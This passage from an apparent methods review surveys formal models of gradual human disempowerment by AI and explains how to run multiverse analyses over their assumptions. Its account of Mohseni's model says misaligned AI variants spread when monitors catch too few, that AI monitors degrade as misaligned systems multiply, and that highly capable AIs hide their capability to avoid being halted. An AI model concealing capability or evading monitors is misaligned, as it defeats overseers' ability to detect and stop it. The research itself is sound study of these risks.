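Even when such a deal exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, and conflict could leave people with less than they had before AI. Suppose independence is 0.6, *m* is 5 percent, and people would lose half their baseline payoff in a conflict. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people's share falls to about 9.5 percent. They end up half as well off as before AI, even though the AI would still gain if it gave them a quarter of the resources.

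People can also have leverage if they are able to harm the AI. If they can destroy a fraction *c* of its full output, the most it would concede rises from 1 − *i* to 1 − *i* + *c*. Against a fully independent AI, with *g* = 4, they would need the ability to destroy more than a quarter of its output.

Without either kind of leverage, people need the AI to care about them. Mohseni measures this by the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on people's payoff rather than its own goal. For a fully independent AI and *g* = 4, the weight has to be at least 0.80 when *K* is 10 and 0.997 when *K* is 1,000.

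These results are proved, but they don't establish that people lose their leverage as AI improves. *K* cancels out of the exchange condition, so a more capable AI that still needs people just as much has no reason to offer them less. Mohseni assumes that greater capability makes the AI more independent, increases its bargaining power, makes conflict worse for people and reduces the harm they can do relative to its output. These assumptions are plausible if AI and robots take over every kind of work, including making chips. But if new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI may continue to depend on them.

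The claim that the AI must be almost perfectly aligned also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as its capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI keeps rising relative to its value to people. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight stays below a limit less than 1.

Mohseni tested how much the results depend on these assumptions by drawing 16,384 combinations of values for seven parameters and solving each under two assumptions about the AI's goals. Exchange alone was enough in 36.8 percent of cases under both assumptions. Near-perfect alignment (a weight of at least 0.9) was necessary in about 42 percent of cases when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't.

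This is closer to a disempowerment share than anything in the other models here. However, the analysis mostly varies numerical parameters and crosses them with only one structural choice. Mohseni varied the bargaining rule separately, at 512 points. Exchange was enough in 36 percent of these under the standard rule and 59 percent under a rule that equalises absolute gains. Mohseni attributes the difference to the arbitrary units of the payoffs, and writes that the shares in the main analysis "are not probabilities", because they depend on the parameter ranges.

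Another result concerns competition among AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned variants leave people a quarter of the resources and misaligned variants leave them nothing, misaligned variants spread unless their expected loss from punishment is at least a quarter of their resources. If monitors take half the resources of each misaligned variant they catch, catching 80 percent of them makes the expected loss 40 percent and they die out, while catching only 40 percent makes it 20 percent and they spread.

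If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants multiply. With an initial detection rate of 80 percent, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than 37.5 percent of the population and take over if they make up more. A sanction in this model can be any loss, including customers leaving or a developer retiring the system, so ordinary market choices could provide some of the sanction.

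The results also depend on treating humanity as one party. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another and each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, a group making up 5 percent of the population controls the AI's essential supplies and stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment weight of 0.81 when independence is 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. With the small group's values for both, the rest would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

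### Racing against a rival

Competition plays a large part in the gradual disempowerment argument, and here there is some experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival companies. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also paid points:

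| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. The company in front won 100 points, or 50 each for a tie. A winner or tied winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, with this probability:

- setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

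The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no setback risk.

Under these rules, a player gains by getting slightly ahead. In a nine-round race in which both players always choose Safe, each gets 9 + 50 = 59 points. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even at the highest maximum risk. Choosing Unsafe in every round would yield only about 12. If the players shared the prize in proportion to their progress, with the other rules unchanged, the single Unsafe choice would yield about 56 points, less than always choosing Safe. How the prize is divided is therefore a structural assumption that can reverse the incentive.

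Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60 percent as at 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk later.

The positive findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that people tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did. When the race was level and they had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

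The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated relationship was small and in the opposite direction.

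The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. It also didn't randomly assign players to be ahead or behind, or control what their rivals had done, so its findings about those factors are associations rather than measured effects.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. With strong selection, the model predicts a sharp switch from Unsafe to Safe play as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the predicted rates of Unsafe play as 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent for the three maximum risks. People showed no such drop. The version of the model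 that best fits their behavior has much weaker selection and more random changes of strategy.

Pham and colleagues, who include both authors of the human experiment, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of Unsafe play was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
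| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano has almost the same average as people, but it plays differently. A rival's previous move predicted people's choices far better than any other factor did, but no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two Gemini models it was the maximum risk. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, people appeared in all eleven groups, while most models were concentrated in a few.

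Language models may also choose a move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. It played Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story used to present the same rules. Such runs are poor evidence of how companies, or AI agents acting for them, would behave in a real race.

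For a model of delegation, the human data best support competitive pressure that depends on what rivals have just done. They give less support to extra pressure on whoever is behind, and none to the idea that raising a developer's own risk from 60 to 90 percent makes it more careful.

### The cost of human control

Even without a rival, an organisation may give up human control because it costs too much. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, modelled a manager who can switch a project back and forth between a person assisted by AI and an AI working alone. The person is more reliable but costs more. The manager chooses how hard to check the AI's work while a person is in charge, and how urgently to press for a switch, so as to maximise the expected value of:

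- project benefits − operating and checking costs − switching costs − a penalty for instability

AI errors tend to come in clusters in this model, since an agent that misreads a file may base its next steps on the mistake:

- error rate = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × the fading influence of past errors

Checking can stop a chain of errors but can't prevent a new one from occasionally starting. The manager has a reason to bring in a person after a cluster of errors and to let the AI work alone again after a period with few or no errors.

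There is some evidence that errors cluster. In 78 recorded sessions of coding agents, which contained 52 errors, a model that took past errors into account predicted new ones better than a model that didn't. A larger set of 950 task runs gave a similar result. Both analyses were exploratory, and neither measured whether human checking breaks chains of errors. That effect is assumed, and all the results about control come from simulated projects.

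In those simulations, the learned policy did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the share of time under human control fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent in projects that began under AI control, and from 99.6 to 19.1 percent in those that began under human control. In projects that began under AI control, the share rose as past errors had more influence on later ones, from 0.9 percent at half the normal influence to 46.4 percent at the normal level and 73.6 percent at one and a half times that level.

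Switching costs, by contrast, favour whoever is already in charge. A higher switching cost reduced human time in projects that began with the AI and increased it in projects that began with a person. A modeller who includes switching costs therefore also has to choose the starting point carefully.

The supervisor in this model sees errors as soon as they occur and never loses skill. If the supervisor saw errors late, they could build up before anyone stepped in. And if people lost skill during long periods of AI control, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, taking back control would become less and less worthwhile. Neither model includes the other's main mechanism, so neither can be used to estimate the size of the combined effect.

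A low share of human time also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has lost control. The manager who leaves the AI in charge for 86 percent of a project can still take back control whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The project may qualify as a loss of control if the disempowerment outcome counts reviewed decisions, as in the toy model, but not if it measures whether people can still reverse the arrangement.

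### Institutions and human resistance

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models three processes that may occur inside governments and reinforce one another. In the model, AI-run information systems draw attention to visible crises, so governments neglect slower problems. Repeated emergencies use up the money and experts needed for long-term planning. AI systems then keep pursuing the values they were given early on, because people no longer have the capacity to revise them.

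In Sahoo's simulations, human institutional capacity falls below a point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to contest AI decisions with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. The result depends on the assumption that institutions won't pay to rebuild lost capacity, because crisis response and AI systems compete for the same money. Sahoo proposes laws that would stop prevention budgets from being diverted to crises. A model with such budgets might have a different end point, so a multiverse analysis should vary whether institutions can protect capacity in this way.

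Jedlička objected that the feedback described by Kulveit and colleagues only ever makes things worse, and the same objection can be made to Sahoo's model. Jedlička's historical cases of resistance range from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023, although he acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

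He also objects to the assumption that the process is the same worldwide. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese state controls its companies more tightly, so AI may spread at different speeds and meet different responses. A model with several countries would have to determine whether cautious countries can stay cautious when others delegate faster. These differences could make disempowerment less likely or only slow it down.

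The objection applies more to some formal models than to others. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, people delegate less when the AI does worse than they do, so human skill persists in one of the end states. Mohseni includes a form of collective resistance in a two-period version of the model, where people can halt AI development after the first period. They do so if the later bargain would leave them worse off than stopping.

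In Mohseni's numerical example, people halted in 65 percent of the later situations when the AI put no weight on their payoff, even though a binding promise could have made both sides better off. When the AI put a weight of 0.8 on their payoff, they halted in 86 percent, because the early bargain was so good that they had more to lose by going on. Under certain conditions, people also can't tell when to stop the AI, because every highly capable AI in the model hides its capability to avoid a halt, whether or not it is aligned.

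Another group of critics doubts that people would lose power at all if AI systems did what their owners wanted. They argue that people could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes from them, the rich would still pay for the culture they like, and political leaders would control the government's AI. Kulveit disputes each claim, arguing that it is hard to own a representative part of an economy that is changing radically, and that people without wages would depend even more on the state to protect their property and pay them benefits. The critics answer that property already depends entirely on the state. But someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a living, which they couldn't do if there were no paid work for people.

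Kulveit replies that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture helps form them. AI systems that produce most culture could therefore change what rich people want without having any money themselves.

He expects AI systems in government to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally run them, much as Britain still does many things in the King's name although the King has little say in them. The critics point out that English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and a forced change of monarch, a history that looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. They also ask why leaders wouldn't notice this happening and change the AI's goals.

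Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Kulveit holds that gradual disempowerment can happen even if "aligned" AI systems do what their developers want and approve of, but not if "aligned" means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. A formal model therefore has to specify whose interests the AI serves. Mohseni's weight refers to people as a whole, so an AI that perfectly obeys a small group of owners could still have a weight near zero.

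The table compares the models on the assumptions from which a specification set could draw.

| Model | Competition | Oversight cost | Institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | None; one person and an AI | None; one remedy makes delegation costlier | None; one remedy penalises detected AI use | Full skill or full delegation, depending on the starting point |
| Mohseni | One AI party in most results; AI variants compete in the result on sanctions | None; monitors have a fixed or falling chance of detecting misaligned AI | Bargaining, sanctions and the option to halt | People fall below their pre-AI payoff if they lack both leverage and a sufficiently aligned AI |
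| Fernández Domingos and Han | Two developers race for one prize | Safe development is slower and pays less per round | None | Share of Unsafe choices |
| Yan and colleagues | None | Separate costs for operating, checking and switching | One manager who can always take back control | Share of time under human control |
| Sahoo | Human deliberation competes with faster AI decisions | Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive delay | Institutions respond to visible crises and don't rebuild lost capacity | Human capacity falls below a point of no return |

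## Listing the defensible modelling choices

The builders of the published delegation models made different assumptions about rivals, the cost of review and the response of institutions. A team that wants to compare such assumptions fairly needs a written list of them, made before anyone knows which combinations end badly. The procedure below combines the steps that Short et al. recommend for data analysis with parts of a protocol for simulations from *How to keep it adequate* by Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022):

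1. Fix the question and the disempowerment outcome, including its thresholds and time limit.
2. Collect the choices by going through the model piece by piece. Technical details count too, such as the order of events within a year.
3. Collect the options at each choice, and note the source or person behind each one.
4. Screen the options. Reject those that nobody can defend, and decide which of the others belong in the same analysis.
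5. Remove combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Freeze the list by publishing it with a date.
7. Run every specification, or a sample drawn by a rule that was part of the frozen list.

### Three outcomes for one run

The toy model's outcome is the share of decisions that people still review, which is easy to measure. Mohseni instead asks whether people end up worse off than before AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a stricter test, defining permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. People could also be prosperous and still be permanently disempowered.

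These outcomes can lead to different conclusions about the same run. One example is the toy model with *a* = 0.1 and no regulator, under two added assumptions. The first is that AI makes better decisions than people, so welfare rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *h*). The second is that parliament can restore human review at any time, as long as at least a quarter of the original reviewing skill survives. That skill shrinks by 4 percent a year.

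| Outcome | Counts as disempowerment if, within 50 years | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | People review less than 10 percent | Review falls below 10 percent in year 22 | Yes |
| Welfare | It falls below 1 | It rises to 1.50 | No |
| Influence with no way back | Review is below 10 percent and parliament can't restore it | Skill falls below a quarter in year 34 | Yes |

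If skill shrinks by only 2 percent a year, the last verdict changes to no, because 36 percent of the skill is left after 50 years. But the skill still drops below a quarter in year 69, and the time limit leaves that loss out. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a civilisation's failure to recover from collapse by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

A modeller can test whether a loss of review is reversible by stopping the run, letting the people in the model use every power they have, and checking whether review recovers. The result depends on which powers the modeller gave them, so in a model without a parliament or similar institution, every loss is permanent by construction.

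Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they say the scale isn't calibrated and don't supply a threshold. They also leave open how influence is distributed among people, so the modeller has to settle these points. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds another possible outcome, "situational" disempowerment, which concerns individual users of AI assistants and is less permanent than the structural kind in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

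The team can record the outcome under each of these definitions for every run, with almost no extra computation. It should then report a separate disempowerment share for each definition rather than pool them. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* requires all the specifications in a set to address the same target, since otherwise a difference between two results may only reflect a difference in target. Shares for disempowerment "within 50 years" and "within 100 years" should also be kept separate, because these are different targets.

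### Options for competition, oversight cost and institutions

A first list could look like this:

| Family | Choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Number of rivals | None; one; several |
| Competition | Prize for speed | The leader takes everything; rivals share the gains |
| Competition | How organisations decide | They imitate whoever did well; they calculate their best move |
| Oversight cost | Cost of reviewing one decision | Constant; falls as tools improve; rises as human skill decays |
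| Institutions | Response to delegation | None; fixed sanctions; sanctions that weaken as delegation spreads; rules that tighten after harm |

"No rivals" belongs on the list because *The Veto Variable* reaches a loss of human control with a single agent. Pham and colleagues cover the case of several rivals by extending the two-company race to larger groups. They changed only the payoff for each round and kept the length of the race, the division of the prize and the risk formula. This makes the two versions easy to compare, but in a real market more rivals might also mean a smaller prize for each.

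According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), existing models of AI development focus largely on winner-takes-all arms races. The review points out that developers could also cooperate, for example by testing one another's systems or by adopting a Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits widely. A team that took its options only from published models would probably miss these possibilities, which would probably make its disempowerment share too high.

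Both imitation and optimisation have precedents in published models. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, strategies spread by imitation, while the manager in Yan and colleagues' model calculates the best policy.

The cost of oversight could rise or fall. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "span of control" from management research and asks how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee. If one person can oversee ten, overseeing each agent costs a tenth of a salary, and tools that raise the number to twenty would halve that cost.

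On the other side, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that people get worse at oversight as they use AI. For example, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is evidence that review gets less reliable, but it doesn't show that review gets more expensive. To model a rising cost, the modeller must also assume that organisations pay for extra training or checking to maintain the standard. If they don't, the cost stays constant and more errors get through. Better tools and decaying skill can also occur together, so "falls" and "rises" in the table refer to the net effect.

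Fixed sanctions keep the same penalty and the same chance of detection throughout the run. Sahoo gives a reason to let them weaken, which is that people lose the capacity to contest decisions as institutions delegate more, even though they keep their votes and formal authority. Detection can also weaken, as with Mohseni's AI monitors, which get worse as misaligned systems multiply.

Rules that tighten after harm have less support in the formal literature. Yan and colleagues' manager brings a person back after a cluster of errors, but only within one organisation. The closest equivalent for a whole society is Jedlička's expectation that people will mobilise. A society could also have both sanctions and rules that tighten, so by Balaji and colleagues' test for grouping options, tightening should be a separate yes-or-no choice. That would give six institutional arrangements, but the table uses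 four to keep it small.

### Which options belong in the same analysis

A list like this can mislead if the team runs every combination of its options. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, simulated data in which inflammation had a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27 percent of the estimates were significant. When they checked whether the options for each choice were really interchangeable, they dropped about 99 percent of the specifications. This left two sets of six, one for each of two causal models that they couldn't decide between.

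They sort choices into three types, which also work for the assumptions of a formal model:

| Type of choice | Example in a delegation model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: no reason to expect a difference that matters | The model updates once a year, or once a month with the rates adjusted | Put both options in the same set |
| Non-equivalent: one option is better, or the options answer different questions | Each year the organisation delegates a tenth of the decisions still under review, or a tenth of all decisions | Drop the worse option, or analyse it separately if it answers a question of its own |
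| Uncertain: the options probably differ, but nobody knows which is right | Oversight gets cheaper, or it gets more expensive | Report the results separately |

In the non-equivalent example, delegating a tenth of all decisions every year would leave people reviewing a negative number of decisions in year 11. Troost and colleagues recommend checking candidate models under extreme conditions, which would reveal this error.

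In statistics, two equally good measures can give somewhat different estimates because of quirks in the sample. A formal model has no sample, so if yearly and monthly updating lead to different conclusions, the team was wrong to think them equivalent and has found an artefact. If the two always lead to the same conclusions, the team should count them as one option.

Most of the choices in the catalogue are uncertain, so strictly following Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice would produce many small analyses and no overall disempowerment share. A workable compromise is to report the share for each option at every uncertain choice. This takes one table, and nobody has to choose which splits to report after seeing the results.

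Cantone and Tomaselli (2023), in *Theory and methods of the multiverse*, are less worried about large sets. They argue that if nobody is trying to bias the result, independent errors tend to cancel out, so a large set may be more reliable than a small, tailored one. This depends on the errors being independent. Modellers who all learned from the same race models will tend to leave out the same things, and adding more specifications of the same kind doesn't correct those omissions.

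### What makes an option defensible

Short et al. suggest testing a data analysis by asking whether the researcher could defend it in peer review if it were the only analysis in the paper. An option in a formal model can pass that test in three ways.

The best support for a modelling choice is evidence about the part of the model it concerns. Troost and colleagues give the example of a simulation of farming in a warmer climate. Nobody can check its forecast of farmers' incomes in advance, but experiments in warm and cold regions can test the part that describes how crops grow. Similarly, a firm could measure what it costs to review a thousand AI decisions.

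Use in a published model is weaker support for an option, because theorists often pick an equation for convenience rather than realism. Huang and Vishnoi say they chose the squared distance in their equation for skill decay to keep the mathematics tractable. They also describe the factor that keeps skill between 0 and 1 as a modelling choice, and make no empirical claim about how people learn.

For some options, such as rules that tighten after harm, the only support may be an expert willing to defend them. The list should then include the expert's name and reasons so that others can reply, rather than just an anonymous "experts consider this plausible".

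Whether an option is defensible can also depend on the conclusion drawn from it. In another of Troost and colleagues' examples, simulated farmers plan perfectly and always help neighbours in trouble. If even these farmers go hungry, real ones probably will too, but if they do well, we learn nothing about real farmers. In a delegation model, a regulator who detects every violation would be similarly idealised. The result is informative if people lose control anyway, and much less so if they don't. A disempowerment share gives both results equal weight, so such an option should be analysed separately.

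The people who write the list matter as much as the criteria. Cantone and Tomaselli observe that a set of specifications shows a lot about what the people who wrote it know. AI agents can draft a list quickly but tend to miss options. The team should therefore recruit people who expect opposite results, such as someone who finds Kulveit and colleagues' argument convincing and someone who shares Jedlička's doubts. Each side writes its options without seeing the other's, and may then challenge the other's options only on the written criteria. Someone outside both camps settles disputes.

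Having both camps contribute options should prevent one-sided omissions, since sceptics are unlikely to forget political resistance and the other side is unlikely to forget competitive pressure. It can't supply options that neither side thinks of, and it tempts each camp to pad the list with variants of its favourite mechanism. Limiting the number of options per side would restrain this padding, but the rules of the exercise would still determine the balance between the camps.

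### Impossible combinations and a frozen list

The catalogue above gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 144 specifications. Some of these make no sense, because an organisation without rivals has no race to win and nobody to imitate. The four versions of "no rivals" are therefore the same, and counting them once reduces the set to 108. This lowers the share of specifications that describe an organisation without rivals from a third to a ninth.

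*Making Uncertainty Visible* deals with the same problem in its study of German-speaking politicians, where the settings for one kind of language classifier don't exist for another. It adds 672 specifications that use trained classifiers to 288 that prompt a language model, for a total of 960.

Other contradictions are easier to overlook. For example, rules that tighten after harm can never take effect in a model without accidents. The team could add accidents to every specification or drop the option. Adding them only to specifications with this option would change two modelling choices at once. Each exclusion needs a written reason that refers to the assumptions. "The result looked implausible" is not an acceptable reason, because it lets the team remove specifications whose conclusions it dislikes.

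Before the first run, the team publishes the list, the outcome rules, the exclusions, the plan for failed runs and any sampling rule. Troost and colleagues advise modellers to document plausible alternatives even if they can't implement them all, so the list should also include options that nobody had time to program. If someone thinks of a good option later, the team can still run it, but should report it as an addition and give the share with and without it.

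Freezing the list gives weaker protection here than in an experiment, where a plan can be registered before the data exist. A theorist can run a small model privately in seconds and then register the list that worked. Cantone and Tomaselli mention that this kind of cheating also occurs with data. It would help to have different people write the list and program the model. *Making Uncertainty Visible* also recommends a registered report, in which reviewers judge the plan before the analysis begins. Reviewers can strike out options then, and a journal that has accepted the plan has less reason to care whether the result is dramatic.

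### When the set is too large to run

Eight choices with three options each give 3⁸ = 6,561 specifications. Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that bad options do more damage as a set grows. If one option at each choice is indefensible, only 2⁸ = 256 specifications, or about 4 percent, contain no indefensible option. Screening the options carefully therefore matters more than having the computing power to run every specification.

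At one second per run, a computer can run all 6,561 specifications once in under two hours. Sampling becomes necessary when each specification needs many runs. With 200 settings of the numerical parameters and 50 repetitions of each to average out chance events, the total is more than 65 million runs.

The simplest solution is a random sample in which every specification has an equal chance of selection. Suppose the team draws 400 of the 6,561 specifications and finds disempowerment in 30 percent of the sample. The share in the full set is then probably within about 4 percentage points of 30 percent. This margin covers only sampling error, so it doesn't measure how well the listed specifications represent the world.

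A random sample can also miss rare combinations. If people keep control only when five particular options occur together, just 27 specifications have that combination, and a sample of 400 has about an 18 percent chance of missing all of them.

Space-filling designs spread the sample evenly instead of leaving coverage to chance. For eight choices with three options each, a design can use only 27 specifications and include every pair of options from different choices exactly three times. This makes it possible to look for choices that matter on their own with little computation. The design can't separate the effects of three or more options acting together, and if impossible combinations are removed, the pairs no longer occur equally often.

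The team can combine the two kinds of sample by starting with a space-filling design, adding a random sample to estimate the share, and then examining surprising results more closely. Cantone and Tomaselli measure the distance between two specifications by the number of choices on which they differ. Each specification here has 16 neighbours at a distance of one, and running them shows which single changes would reverse its verdict. Short et al. mention that machine learning can predict the results of specifications nobody has run. For disempowerment models, such predictions would be both most useful and riskiest near the points where a small change in the assumptions reverses the outcome.

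It is better to give each numerical parameter a range, and sample from it within each structure, than to list a few values as if they were structural options. The toy model listed *a* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.05 for convenience, but a rate can take any value in between, and listing five values instead of two would change the count arbitrarily. Latin hypercube sampling, a common method, divides each range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Giving every structure the same number of runs prevents those with many parameters from counting more than those with few. The team then reports the fraction of each structure's parameter settings that end in disempowerment.

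The ranges should come from something measurable, because the same symbol can mean different things in different equations. For example, an organisation that has delegated half its decisions (*h* = 0.5) might give up a tenth of its remaining review in one year, so that *h* falls by 0.05. Under proportional pressure, *a* × *h* = 0.05, so *a* is 0.1. Under weakening pressure, *a* × *h*² = 0.05, so *a* is 0.2. The original toy model set *a* to 0.1 in both equations, and people under weakening pressure still reviewed 16 percent of decisions after 50 years. With *a* = 0.2, they lose control in year 43. The reversal therefore depended on the value chosen for *a* as well as on the shape of the equation.

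## A worked example with 36 specifications

Unlike the toy model of delegation, which had one organisation, the model below has many organisations that copy one another. It is small enough to solve completely by hand. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Let *x* be the share of organisations that delegate fully. The others keep human review. The share changes as follows:

- rate of change of *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × *A*(*x*)
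- *A*(*x*) = *k* + *c*(*x*) − 0.2 − *s*(*x*)

*A*(*x*) is the advantage of delegating over reviewing. An organisation that delegates gains *k* by being faster than its competitors and saves the oversight cost *c*(*x*). It also expects to lose 0.2 from errors that nobody catches, and it pays a sanction *s*(*x*), such as a fine. When the advantage is positive, organisations that review start to copy those that delegate, and the reverse happens when it is negative. The factor *x* × (1 − *x*) makes change slow when nearly all organisations behave alike, because few examples of the alternative exist to copy.

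A specification counts as disempowerment if *x* approaches a value above 0.9 in the long run. This outcome measures how widespread delegation is, but not whether people could reverse it.

The options are simplified versions of those in the catalogue of modelling choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Competitive gain, *k* | 0; 0.25 |
| Oversight cost saved, *c*(*x*) | Constant: 0.3; falling: 0.3 × (1 − *x*); rising: 0.3 × (1 + *x*) |
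| Sanction, *s*(*x*) | None: 0; fixed: 0.5; weakening: 0.5 × (1 − *x*) |
| Starting value of *x* | 0.1; 0.6 |

The saving falls if better tools make review cheaper as delegation spreads and rises if skilled reviewers become scarce. The options combine into 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications.

### Solving three specifications

In the version with no competitive gain, a constant saving and no sanction, the advantage is 0 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.1 for every value of *x*. Because the advantage is always positive, *x* rises towards 1 from either starting point, and both specifications count as disempowerment. From a start of 0.1, *x* takes about 44 units of time to pass 0.9.

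If the saving falls instead, the advantage becomes 0.3 × (1 − *x*) − 0.2 = 0.1 − 0.3*x*, which is zero at *x* = 1/3. The advantage is 0.07 when *x* starts at 0.1, so delegation spreads, and −0.08 when *x* starts at 0.6, so delegation retreats. In both cases *x* settles at 1/3, where organisations do equally well with and without review. Neither specification counts as disempowerment, although a third of organisations end up with no human review.

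Now take a competitive gain of 0.25, a constant saving and a weakening sanction:

- *A*(*x*) = 0.25 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 × (1 − *x*) = −0.15 + 0.5*x*

This advantage is zero at *x* = 0.3, but here it rises with *x*, which makes 0.3 a tipping value. If *x* starts at 0.1, the advantage is −0.10, so delegation shrinks, the sanction gets stronger, and *x* falls to 0. If *x* starts at 0.6, the advantage is 0.15, so delegation grows, the sanction gets weaker, and *x* rises to 1.

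### All 36 results

The other specifications work the same way, because *A*(*x*) is a straight line in all of them and can cross zero at most once. If it never crosses, *x* goes to 1 or 0 from both starts. A downward crossing is a resting point, and an upward crossing is a tipping value. The table gives the advantage in each version and the final value of *x* from a start of 0.1 and then from 0.6:

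| Sanction | Saving | *A*(*x*) if *k* = 0 | Final *x* | *A*(*x*) if *k* = 0.25 | Final *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.35 | 1, 1 |
| None | Falling | 0.1 − 0.3*x* | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.35 − 0.3*x* | 1, 1 |
| None | Rising | 0.1 + 0.3*x* | 1, 1 | 0.35 + 0.3*x* | 1, 1 |
| Fixed | Constant | −0.4 | 0, 0 | −0.15 | 0, 0 |
| Fixed | Falling | −0.4 − 0.3*x* | 0, 0 | −0.15 − 0.3*x* | 0, 0 |
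| Fixed | Rising | −0.4 + 0.3*x* | 0, 0 | −0.15 + 0.3*x* | 0, 1 |
| Weakening | Constant | −0.4 + 0.5*x* | 0, 0 | −0.15 + 0.5*x* | 0, 1 |
| Weakening | Falling | −0.4 + 0.2*x* | 0, 0 | −0.15 + 0.2*x* | 0, 0 |
| Weakening | Rising | −0.4 + 0.8*x* | 0, 1 | −0.15 + 0.8*x* | 0, 1 |

Fourteen of the 36 specifications end in disempowerment, a share of 38.9 percent.

Two rules reproduce every verdict in the table. Without a sanction, delegation takes over unless the saving falls and there is no competitive gain. With a sanction, it takes over only from the higher start, and only if the saving doesn't fall and at least two of these conditions hold: the saving rises, there is a competitive gain, and the sanction weakens.

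### How to report the results

Plots designed for data analysis suit a model like this one. *Boba*, a tool for building multiverse analyses, comes from data analysis. *Boba* (2020) describes multiverse analysis as a form of parameter space analysis, which researchers first proposed for simulation models.

The basic display is the two-panel plot from specification-curve analysis, with the sorted final values of *x* above the options. Here the curve has three steps, with 20 specifications at 0, two at 1/3 and 14 at 1. Sorting doesn't determine the order within a step, so the analyst should arrange tied specifications by a stated rule, for example by sanction and then by saving. Otherwise, the marks in the lower panel may form meaningless patterns.

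A plot with 36 columns is easy to read, but larger plots are not. *IPMAN* reports that matching results to options is hard in a plot of only 144 specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted just 250 of their 1,728 hurricane specifications, the lowest and highest 50 and 200 random ones.

A smooth density plot has room for any number of specifications, but it doesn't show their options. It also encourages what Hall and colleagues (2022) call the "illusion of probability", because a tall peak looks like a likely result. In this model the plot would have a large peak at 0 and a smaller one at 1, and readers could easily mistake these for the chances of two futures.

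The second item to report is a table of results by option, which also condenses the lower panel of the plot:

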